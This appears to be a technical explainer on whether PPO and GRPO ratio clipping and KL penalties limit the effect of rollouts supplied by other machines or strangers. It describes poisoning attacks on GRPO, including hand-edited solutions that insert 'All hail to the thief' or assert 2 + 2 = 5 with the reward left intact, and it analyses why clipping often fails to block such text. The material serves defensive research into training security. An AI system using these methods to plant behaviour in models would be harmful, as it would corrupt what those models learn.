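# Importance-ratio clipping and KL penalties in PPO and GRPO as filters against foreign rollouts

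## What are importance ratios, clipping and KL penalties, and what makes a rollout foreign?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker or a second model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Much of this training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a 2024 variant. Both algorithms weight each piece of text by a ratio of two probabilities and clip that ratio to limit its effect when it is far from one. Many set-ups also add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from a fixed model.

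Importance-ratio clipping and KL penalties keep updates small. They are now also used in systems where one machine writes the answers and another learns from them, and the first machine may belong to a stranger. This raises the question of whether they also limit the effect of outside text on the model.

### Probabilities, rewards and advantages

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and then draws one. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole response is the product

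$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Multiplying thousands of small numbers defeats a computer's arithmetic, so programs add logarithms instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has about −6.9. The model can compute these numbers for any text, including text it did not write: a single pass over a finished response yields the log-probability of every token in it, as the code in Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, shows step by step.

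In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy. A rollout is a prompt together with a response sampled for training, and its reward, which is a score. For mathematics the reward is often 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training tries to raise the expected reward, and the slope of that quantity with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is the policy gradient:

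$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The trainer takes a sampled response, finds the weight change that would make its tokens more probable, scales that change by the reward $R$, and averages over many responses. The subscript $y \sim p$ means that the formula holds only for responses sampled from the policy being trained.

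Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so both algorithms replace them with an advantage $A$, which measures how much better a response scored than some baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

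Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. Each response usually gets a single score at the end, so the same $A_i$ applies to every token of response $i$, whether or not that token had anything to do with the answer. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), a study of attacks on GRPO, identifies this uniform credit across tokens as the algorithm's weakness.

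### Why samples from elsewhere need a ratio

Suppose the responses come from a different distribution, $q$. An average over them is then an average over the wrong population, and the standard repair is to reweight each sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y)\right].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. If a token has probability 0.3 under $p$ and 0.1 under $q$, then a thousand draws from $q$ contain it about 100 times, and a weight of 3 makes those count as 300. If a token has probability 0.1 under $p$ and 0.5 under $q$, it appears about 500 times, and a weight of 0.2 makes those count as 100. The ratio looks like a filter in the second case because text that the sampler produces often and the current policy would rarely produce gets a small weight.

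The identity holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every response possible under $p$, because no weight can restore a response that never appears. Using it also requires knowing $q$. The correction applies to the average over many draws, not to any single response.

Small per-token differences compound over a long response. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls the gradient with whole-response ratios usually intractable for this reason. Trainers commonly give each token its own ratio instead, which the paper justifies as a first-order approximation. If each token's ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, the product over the response is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ as long as the $\delta_t$ are small enough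 to ignore their products. The approximation is good when $p$ and $q$ are close and degrades as they separate, so it is poorly suited to text from an entirely different source.

### The two objectives, and what their authors wanted from them

PPO puts the per-token ratio into an objective that the trainer maximises. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for the old policy, the one in the denominator:

$$r_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \bar r_t = \operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(r_t A_t,\ \bar r_t A_t)\big].$$

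The clip function returns $r_t$ if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer bound otherwise. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms gives a token no gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below $1-\varepsilon$.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take several optimisation steps on each batch so that they needed fewer samples. With the plain policy gradient, this often led to "destructively large policy updates". The importance ratio starts at one and changes only because the policy has changed since it generated the batch, so clipping removes the incentive to change the policy enough to push the ratio outside a set range around one. They tested the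 method on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, and 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The same experiments included a KL penalty as an alternative. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another; for next-token distributions $p$ and $p'$ it is

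$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{p'(v)},$$

with $v$ running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Schulman and colleagues charged the new policy for its divergence from the old one, and their best setting scored 0.74, somewhat below the clip.

Language-model training also uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The reference model stays fixed while the old policy changes with every batch, so this penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole of training, whereas Schulman and colleagues' version limits how far it moves in a single step. Shao and colleagues write in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that the penalty is meant to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model, which happens when a policy learns to produce answers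 that an imperfect reward model scores higher but that are no better.

Shao and colleagues' paper is also the origin of GRPO. Their complaint about PPO was its value model, typically about as large as the policy and hence a heavy load on memory and computation. (Lambert puts each model at about 14 gigabytes for a policy of seven billion parameters, before counting anything that training itself needs.) Group comparison makes the value model unnecessary. The GRPO objective is

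$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \sum_{t} \frac{\min(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar r_{i,t}A_i) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}{|y_i|},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $r_{i,t}$ is the ratio of its $t$-th token, $\bar r_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$ and groups of 64. Later practice has often been lighter, and Blagoev and colleagues point to several papers that propose dropping the term and leave it out themselves.

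Neither paper presents clipping or the KL penalty as a defence against foreign rollouts. In both algorithms, the samples always come from the old policy, because the trainer copies its weights, generates responses with the copy, and uses the copy's probabilities as the denominator of the importance ratio. So $p_{\text{old}}$ and $q$ are the same, and the trainer doesn't need to check where a response came from.

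### Why generation moved to other machines

Generation is slow because models generate one token at a time and reasoning models produce long responses. In one workload that *CTRL* (2026) describes, the median response was 8,519 tokens long, and 19.1% of responses hit a cap of about 16,000. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which rollout takes roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. The paper's own measurements, on shorter production-style responses, were 49% and 58%.

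Engineers therefore split the work between a sampler, which generates rollouts with software built for fast generation, and a trainer, which computes gradients and updates the policy with different software. If the trainer waits for the slowest response, expensive hardware sits idle, so many systems run the two at once and train on responses from slightly older weights.

Once generation and training are separate, they can run in different places. Training across machines usually requires moving gradients as large as the model, whereas a sampler sends back only text or token IDs. *ECHO-2* (2026) keeps training in one place and spreads rollout generation over a wide-area network to cut costs. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on trusted nodes, using rollouts from machines that anyone could enrol, some of them with consumer graphics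 cards. Generation, the outsourced part, used about 4.5 times as much computation as training. Blagoev and colleagues study a system with no central trainer, in which every participant generates responses, exchanges them with the others as plain text, and updates its own model.

Strangers who supply rollouts may run a smaller model than they promised, stop responses early to save computation, or pick easy problems. Jaghouar and colleagues guarded against all three. A hostile supplier might instead try to change what the model learns.

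### Four kinds of foreign rollout

A foreign rollout is one whose tokens did not come from the trainer's current policy. This can happen for four kinds of reasons, which differ widely in how they affect the importance ratio.

Stale weights are the most ordinary cause of foreign rollouts. The sampler ran an earlier version of the same model, and the resulting gap is called policy lag. In *INTELLECT-2*, new weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the samplers, so rollouts came from weights two or more steps old. Lag would have arisen even without this delay, because the run split each batch of 4,096 responses into eight successive updates, and the policy had already changed seven times before the last one. In asynchronous systems, several versions of the model can each generate part of a single long response.

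Even with identical weights, the sampler and trainer compute slightly different probabilities for the same token because they use different low-level routines and sometimes different precision. Even a single engine can give different outputs for the same input, depending on what other inputs it processes at the same time. Zheng and colleagues add that the effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a small numerical difference can change which sub-networks the token passes through.

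These two gaps separate cleanly. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, have the trainer evaluate each token once more at the sampler's weights, which gives a third probability, $p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, and an exact split:

$$\log p - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p - \log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}})}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}} - \log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

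Suppose a token has probability 0.30 under the current policy, 0.25 when the trainer runs the older weights, and 0.24 according to the sampler. The full ratio is 0.30/0.24 = 1.25, which is the product of a factor of 1.2 from staleness and about 1.04 from numerics. Li and colleagues find that the numerical part stays roughly constant during training, while the staleness part grows with the trainer's updates.

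Another model may have written the text, either as a cheaper substitute for the promised one or by design, since some decentralised schemes let participants run different architectures. The text still comes from a distribution $q$, but the trainer cannot compute it without that model's weights. The line between a different model and a numerical difference is blurry. An engineer who chose to compress a model to eight-bit numbers would see the copy as the same model with coarser arithmetic, while one who paid for the full version would see it as a substitute.

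Finally, a person or a script may have written or edited the text. In one attack, Blagoev and colleagues took worked solutions from a dataset and added the phrase "All hail to the thief" to the start of the reasoning. In another, they wrote solutions by hand in which 2 + 2 = 5. They left the reward intact in both attacks.

Hand-edited text has no natural sampling distribution, so there is no fact about how probable an inserted phrase was. One could assign it probability 1, on the grounds that the editor was certain to insert it, or use the probability some model gives it, but the model's probability doesn't describe how the text was produced. If a model continues writing after the insertion, its later tokens do have real probabilities, conditional on a beginning that it might almost never have produced. A trainer can still compute a ratio from an assigned probability, but the identity behind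 importance ratios doesn't justify it, because that identity assumes draws from a known $q$.

If someone samples many responses from the current policy and submits only the longest, the submitted rollout is a biased sample. It is still not foreign in the sense used here, because the policy generated its tokens.

### What filtering would mean

The gradient of the ratio $r_t$ is $r_t \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, so apart from the KL term response $i$ contributes to GRPO's update in proportion to

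$$g_i = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t w_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $w_{i,t}$ equals the ratio if the token survives the clip and zero if it does not. Filtering would mean that a foreign rollout moves the weights less than an ordinary one with the same reward. To compare like with like, take the same prompt and the same rewards in the rest of the group, so that the two responses have the same advantage, and ask whether $g_i$ is smaller for the foreign one.

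The condition on reward is needed because wrong answers already get low scores, and when the scorer catches bad text, it does so independently of the importance ratio. A device that merely makes every update smaller isn't a filter either, so a KL penalty would count as one only if it reduced updates from foreign rollouts more than updates from ordinary ones.

The weights $w_{i,t}$ alone could also mislead, because the log-probability of an unlikely token has a steeper slope. The slope with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. Text that is unlikely under the model therefore tends to produce larger gradients before any ratio is applied, and a filter has to more than cancel that difference. Whether it can depends on the ratio's denominator. The trainer can compute the denominator for text generated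 by an older version of the model, but somebody has to make one up for an edited sentence.

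## What does the clip do to a single token?

For each token, PPO's objective takes the smaller of two terms, and the token changes the model only if that term varies with the policy. Outside the clipping range the clipped term is constant, so whether the token changes the model depends on which term is smaller, which depends on the sign of the advantage.

### When a token keeps its gradient

With a positive advantage, $A$ comes out of the minimum as a common factor:

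$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A\big) = A\,\min(r,\ 1+\varepsilon) \qquad (A > 0).$$

When the advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes only if $r$ is above $1+\varepsilon$. If $r$ is below $1-\varepsilon$, clipping raises it to $1-\varepsilon$, but the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it uses $r$ itself and the gradient remains.

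Taking out a negative factor turns the minimum into a maximum:

$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A\big) = A\,\max(r,\ 1-\varepsilon) \qquad (A < 0).$$

Now the gradient vanishes only below $1-\varepsilon$. However far $r$ rises above one, the maximum is still $r$.

Since the gradient of $r$ is $r\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, both cases fit into one line:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = m_t\, r_t\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & A_t > 0 \text{ and } r_t > 1+\varepsilon \\ 0 & A_t < 0 \text{ and } r_t < 1-\varepsilon \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

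The clip determines only the switch $m_t$. The ratio $r_t$ is a separate factor that scales the token's gradient whenever the switch is on.

Schulman and colleagues deliberately made the clip asymmetric. If a rewarded token's ratio is already above $1+\varepsilon$, the policy has moved in the right direction, and raising the ratio further does not increase the objective. If the ratio has fallen instead, the gradient remains and pushes it back up. This reasoning assumes that every ratio starts at one, but a foreign token's ratio can be 0.001 or 5 before the trainer takes its first step, provided that the denominator is the probability the sampler assigned to the token when drawing it.

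### Four tokens

Suppose one token had probability 0.5 under the sampler and has 0.0005 under the current policy, a ratio of 0.001. Another had probability 0.1 under the sampler and has 0.5 under the current policy, a ratio of 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of either $+1$ or $-1$ for each token, there are four cases.

| Ratio | Advantage | Smaller term | Weight on the token's gradient |
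|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1 | min(0.001, 0.8) = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | −1 | min(−0.001, −0.8) = −0.8, a constant | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | min(5, 1.2) = 1.2, a constant | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | min(−5, −1.2) = −5 | 5, and no upper limit as the ratio grows |

The most important case for an attack is an improbable token in a rewarded response. The clip does nothing to it, but the ratio shrinks its gradient by a factor of a thousand, which more than offsets the steeper log-probability slope of improbable tokens. The gradient with respect to the token's own logit is 0.001 × 0.9995, or about 0.001. For an ordinary token with probability 0.9 and a ratio of one, it is 0.1, a hundred times as much.

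If the response did badly, the improbable token has no effect, which is reasonable because the current policy hardly ever produces it.

An engineer who wants a simpler or faster algorithm might well remove the ratio and keep the clip. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each in turn in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Training became unstable when they removed the clip. When they instead kept the clip and fixed the weight at one, stability hardly changed and the scores improved only slightly more slowly. Two other variants of GRPO gave similar results. In a third, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, removing the clip also did no harm within 300 steps.

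All these rollouts came from recent versions of the model being trained, so the ratios had little to correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, averaged the ratios over whole responses in ordinary GRPO training and found that they were typically about 1.0004. They too fixed all the importance weights at one and got comparable final accuracy. Both experiments show that there is little reason to keep the weight when a model trains on its own recent rollouts, but they don't show that it can be dropped when the rollouts are foreign.

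Zhang and colleagues then drop the ratio altogether. Their method leaves out responses to which the current policy already assigns high probability (a geometric mean above about 0.86 per token) and gives all others a weight of one. It matched GRPO on mathematics benchmarks (an average of 26.0 against 25.5 for the three-billion-parameter model) and cut training time by about 18%. It would do the reverse of filtering out foreign rollouts, because it gives full weight to text that the policy would almost never write and excludes the policy's most typical text.

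### The open corner

A token with ratio 5 and a negative advantage has a weight of 5, and the objective does not cap that weight. The ratio is limited only because the current policy's probability cannot exceed one, so the ratio cannot exceed one over the old policy's probability. For a token to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.001, the limit is 1,000.

Suppose a small model writes the rollouts and gives a sound reasoning step probability 0.01, while the current policy gives it 0.6, so the importance ratio is 60. If a rollout includes that step but ends in a wrong answer, the update pushes the policy away from the step with 60 times the usual weight. If the answer is right, the clip removes the gradient because the ratio is above its upper limit of 1.2, and the step gets no credit. Over many such rollouts, the updates can only lower the step's probability, whereas plain importance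 weighting would have counted both outcomes.

Large ratios are rare when the sampler draws from the distribution in the denominator. The average ratio over its draws is then at most one, so the chance of drawing a token with a ratio of 60 or more is at most 1 in 60. But each such token weighs at least as much as 60 tokens with a ratio of one, and a batch contains millions of tokens.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) points out that GRPO is more exposed to this gap than the original PPO, although the formula has it in both algorithms. PPO uses a value model to estimate a separate advantage for each token, so a useful token seldom receives a strongly negative one. Under GRPO, if two responses share their first eight tokens and only one ends in the right answer, those eight tokens get a positive advantage in the correct response and a negative advantage in the incorrect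 one.

### Two repairs for the same corner

The earlier repair comes from a computer game. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents at Tencent to play one-on-one matches of *Honor of Kings*. Their system collected play from many machines at once, and the policies behind that play could "differ considerably from the current policy". This is close to the problem of foreign rollouts, though all the policies were Tencent's own. They saw that a huge ratio with a negative advantage would let the policy move very far in one update, and added an outer maximum for tokens with $A < 0$:

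$$\max\Big(\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A\big),\ cA\Big), \qquad c > 1.$$

They set $c = 3$ and called the method dual-clip PPO. For the token with ratio 5 and advantage −1, the inner minimum is −5 and the outer maximum is −3. Because −3 is a constant, the token has no gradient, so its weight drops from 5 to zero, not to 3. A token with ratio 2.9 has a weight of 2.9, and one with ratio 3.1 has a weight of zero.

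The agents beat the public in 2,096 of 2,100 matches, which is evidence for the system as a whole. Ye and colleagues removed several components to test what they contributed, but they did not remove the dual clip.

Jaghouar and colleagues arrived at the same clip while trying to fix unstable training. The loss and gradient size spiked, the model then collapsed, and the instability was worse in larger models. They traced much of it to the lack of an upper bound on the ratio when the advantage is negative, where ratios could reach "a hundred or much higher". Their two-sided clipping replaces $r$ with $\min(r, \delta)$ in the unclipped term, with $\delta = 4$ in the main run and $\varepsilon$ still at 0.2. They wanted $\delta$ well above $1+\varepsilon$ so that the policy could still make large moves away from bad responses. For a negative advantage, the term equals $A$ times the ratio clipped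 to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which is exactly the dual clip with $c = \delta$.

They write that "training stabilized significantly" after the change, but they don't show a run that differs only in that change. Other instabilities remained. Gradients grew gradually over training, the share of tokens outside the clipping range rose with them, and the team also had to cap the size of the whole gradient at 0.1. The trainer computed the denominator from its own weights at the start of each step, so the enormous ratios were not a sign of tampering by strangers.

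Liu and Chen provide better evidence that the high-ratio corner matters. They compared clipping rules on the same data with the same optimiser. Their rule removes the gradient of every token whose ratio is outside 0.8 to 1.2, whatever the sign of its advantage. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached an average accuracy of 20.7% on three mathematics competitions, against 17.5% for plain GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 53.3% to 49.7% under GRPO and rose to 55.3% under their rule. When they closed the gaps separately, the high-ratio corner accounted for most of the difference. Their rule also beat the dual clip at $c = 3$, so a bound as loose as 3 or 4 may miss part of the benefit. Their rule gives the improbable rewarded token zero weight instead of 0.001, so it is one of the few rules whose clip itself suppresses such a token.

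### Raising the upper bound

Other changes loosen the clip, on the view that it suppresses too much. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With a bound of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the bound does not restrict it. The clip therefore holds back rare tokens while common ones grow, and the model's responses to a problem soon become nearly identical. Adding the higher bound to a recipe that already included one other change raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36 to 38.

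Raising the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 changes none of the four cases in the table, because a ratio of 5 exceeds both. If a foreign token keeps appearing, the clip slows its learning but does not prevent it, and the higher bound slows it less. Suppose a token starts at probability 0.01 and appears in rewarded responses in every batch. Each time, its ratio rises exactly to the bound, and the trainer's latest weights then provide the new denominator. The token's probability passes 0.5 after 22 batches with a bound of 1.2, and after 16 with 1.28.

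The ratio is a crude measure of how far the policy has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ratio clipping penalises low-probability tokens too much and high-probability tokens too little. A token that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles its ratio, though its probability rises by only one percentage point. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 loses 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still inside the clipping range. The paper proposes limiting the divergence between the two policies' distributions directly, using an approximation that takes little compute because it distinguishes only between the sampled token and all other tokens.

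### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

The company MiniMax objected to removing any token's gradient. In the experiments for *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. One update pushed their ratios over the bound. The team made 16 updates per batch, so these tokens contributed nothing to the later updates. Raising the bound, as in *DAPO*, helped less in this setting.

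Their replacement, CISPO, truncates the weight and does not switch the token off:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = \min(r_t,\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

CISPO keeps a gradient for every token, whether its advantage is positive or negative. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps. MiniMax still used it in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) chose it after Khatri and colleagues compared recent algorithms and ranked it best for final performance.

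CISPO has a mixed effect on foreign rollouts. It caps the weight of punished tokens with high ratios, which PPO leaves unbounded, so a punished token with ratio 100 gets only the maximum weight. But it also keeps the gradient from rewarded tokens with high ratios, which PPO would set to zero. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) allows CISPO weights between 0 and 5 in its experiments, so a rewarded foreign token gains weight as its probability rises during a batch, up to five times the normal amount.

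The lower bound of that range matters even more. MiniMax sets no positive lower bound, so a ratio of 0.001 still gives a weight of 0.001. The general definition of CISPO allows one, and setting it to 0.8 would raise the same token's weight to 0.8. A lower bound of 0.8 cannot do this in PPO, because the minimum in the objective keeps the original ratio for rewarded tokens. Using the familiar range of 0.8 to 1.2 in CISPO would therefore remove most of the suppression of foreign text.

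TOPR, an algorithm described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), applies no importance ratio to responses with a positive reward, so improbable rewarded text has full weight by design. For responses with a negative reward, it computes one ratio for the whole response and truncates it to between 0 and 1.

### Reversing the weight

Wang and colleagues think the ratio weights rewarded tokens backwards. Within a GRPO response, only the ratio makes tokens' weights differ. If the probability of a token in a correct answer has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, the update should raise it again, but the token's weight is only 1/9. A token that has already become more probable gets extra weight, so the update reinforces it further. They blame this for the repetition and loss of variety they saw in GRPO runs.

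Their algorithm, ASPO, keeps the clip but weights tokens with a positive advantage by the reciprocal of the ratio, so the token with a ratio of 1/9 now gets a weight of 9. A cap limits very large weights without removing the gradient. Across six mathematics benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 65.7 with ASPO and 63.3 with GRPO, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 71.8 with ASPO and 68.8 with GRPO.

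The weights for the four tokens under these rules are as follows.

| Ratio and advantage | PPO, GRPO | Two-sided clip, δ = 4 | Upper bound 1.28 | CISPO, range 0 to 5 | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, +1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000, reduced to the cap |
| 0.001, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 5, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | limited by a dual clip |

ASPO amplifies updates on improbable rewarded tokens instead of suppressing them. Its argument assumes that a low ratio means the policy recently produced the token and then drifted away from it, which was true in Wang and colleagues' experiments. For a foreign token, a low ratio can instead mean that the policy would never have written it. Both cases produce a low ratio, so a rule that helps good tokens recover also makes the policy learn foreign text faster.

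## When is the ratio always one, so that clipping filters nothing?

An improbable token in a rewarded response gets a weight of 0.001 only if the ratio's denominator is the probability that the sampler gave the token. Many trainers instead run every response through their own weights before updating on a batch, and use the resulting token probabilities as the old policy's. At the first update, the numerator and denominator come from the same weights and the same text, so every ratio is exactly one, whether an older checkpoint, another model or a person wrote the response.

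A token with a ratio of one can still change the model. The program treats the denominator as a constant, so the ratio's gradient is $r_t \nabla_\theta \log p$. Every clipping range contains one, so at $r_t = 1$ the clip is inactive and the update is the plain policy gradient, $A_t \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. If a trainer makes one update per batch and then recomputes the denominator, the ratio is one at every update.

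### Who uses this arrangement

Zhang and colleagues describe recomputing the old probabilities on the trainer as the standard implementation. The sampler's software computes slightly different probabilities, and using those in the denominator would make the ratios start out as noise around one. Recomputing avoids this but requires an extra pass over the batch. For 128 responses of 32,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the pass takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

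When the trainer makes only one update per batch, it can skip the extra pass that computes the old probabilities and instead use a frozen copy of the ones it computes for the update. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) did this on an open network where strangers supplied the rollouts. The ratio was exactly one for all 158 updates, so clipping filtered nothing, and the paper used a different method to deal with foreign text.

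The same training library can support different denominators, so knowing the library doesn't tell you which one a system uses. Li and colleagues used the open-source library verl to run both PPO, with the denominator computed from the trainer's latest weights, and their own method, with the denominator computed from the sampler's weights. Whether the ratio is always one depends on whose probabilities form the denominator and how many updates the trainer makes before refreshing them.

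An inactive clip also does nothing to slow the policy's change. Zhang and colleagues trained their three-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number game with one update per batch. The run improved at first, but it moved far from the reference model and collapsed within 800 steps, despite a small KL penalty. They attribute the collapse to the inactive clip. Small numerical differences between sampler and trainer may also have contributed, through the drift derived below. Either way, the model generated the rollouts itself, so the experiment tests whether clipping slows the policy's change, not whether it filters out foreign rollouts.

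### The push on an improbable token

A model turns its raw scores, or logits, $\ell_v$ into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, so

$$\log p_y = \ell_y - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial \ell_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial \ell_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y).$$

At a ratio of one and an advantage of +1, these derivatives are the push that one sampled token gives to the logits. A token with probability 0.95 pushes its own logit up by 0.05, and a token with probability 0.001 pushes its own up by 0.999, about twenty times as much. For the foreign token that had probability 0.5 under the sampler and 0.0005 under the current policy, the push was about 0.001 with the sampler's probability in the denominator. Recomputing the denominator under the current policy raises it to 0.9995, about a thousand times as much.

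The update pushes the rare token's logit harder, but a rare token's probability responds weakly to its logit, so the probability need not rise by a larger amount. It does rise by a larger proportion. Counting only the effect through the token's own logit, a small step raises $\log p_y$ in proportion to $(1-p_y)^2$, which is 0.998 for the rare token and 0.0025 for the common one. The rare token's probability therefore grows about 400 times as fast relative to its size, but it starts so low that the step must be repeated many times before anyone sees the token in the model's output.

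### A speed limit

If the trainer makes several updates per batch, the ratios move away from one after the first update, and clipping can take effect. But the next batch uses a new denominator, so the ratio returns to one and no longer reflects how improbable the token was at the start.

Take a token with probability 0.000001 that appears in rewarded responses in every batch, and let its ratio rise exactly to the upper bound of 1.2 each time. After $n$ batches its probability is $0.000001 \times 1.2^n$, which passes 0.5 when

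$$n = \frac{\ln 500{,}000}{\ln 1.2} \approx 72.$$

With DAPO's bound of 1.28, the change takes 54 batches. For comparison, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran 250 steps for their smaller models in *AREAL*, a paper on asynchronous training. If the denominator had stayed at its original value, the same bound would have stopped the token's probability at 0.0000012. The clip therefore limits how fast the probability changes, but not how far it can eventually move.

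Each token has its own ratio, so if ten consecutive tokens each become 1.2 times as probable in a single batch, the whole phrase becomes about 6.2 times as probable.

The figure of 72 batches is illustrative, and a real token could take more or fewer. The clip removes a token's gradient only after its ratio has crossed the bound, so it does not limit the size of the update that crosses it. The first update of every batch starts at a ratio of one, so its size depends on the learning rate and the gradient. MiniMax's team saw a single update carry rare tokens past the bound. Even after the clip removes a token's own gradient, updates from other tokens can keep raising its probability because all tokens share the same weights. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out more generally that PPO's clip sets no real bound on the divergence between two policies, since it depends only on the one token sampled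 at each position.

A phrase that appears in only one batch in a hundred would need about 7,200 batches at the same rate, and honest responses in the batches between its appearances could push it back down. With one update per batch, the clipping limit of 1.2 has no effect.

### Drift toward the sampler

Rare tokens push hard in ordinary training too, and do no harm there, because they are rare. Consider a token with probability 0.001 and a constant advantage of +1. Once in a thousand draws it comes up and pushes its own logit by +0.999. In the other 999 draws some other token comes up and pushes this logit by −0.001. The average is

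$$0.001 \times 0.999 - 0.999 \times 0.001 = 0.$$

If the tokens are instead drawn from a sampler that gives the same token probability 0.5, the average push becomes $0.5 \times 0.999 - 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.499$. Fanucci and El Hassani write that, in general, the expected push on each logit under a constant advantage is $q_v - p_v$. The policy moves toward the sampler even though the rewards contain no information.

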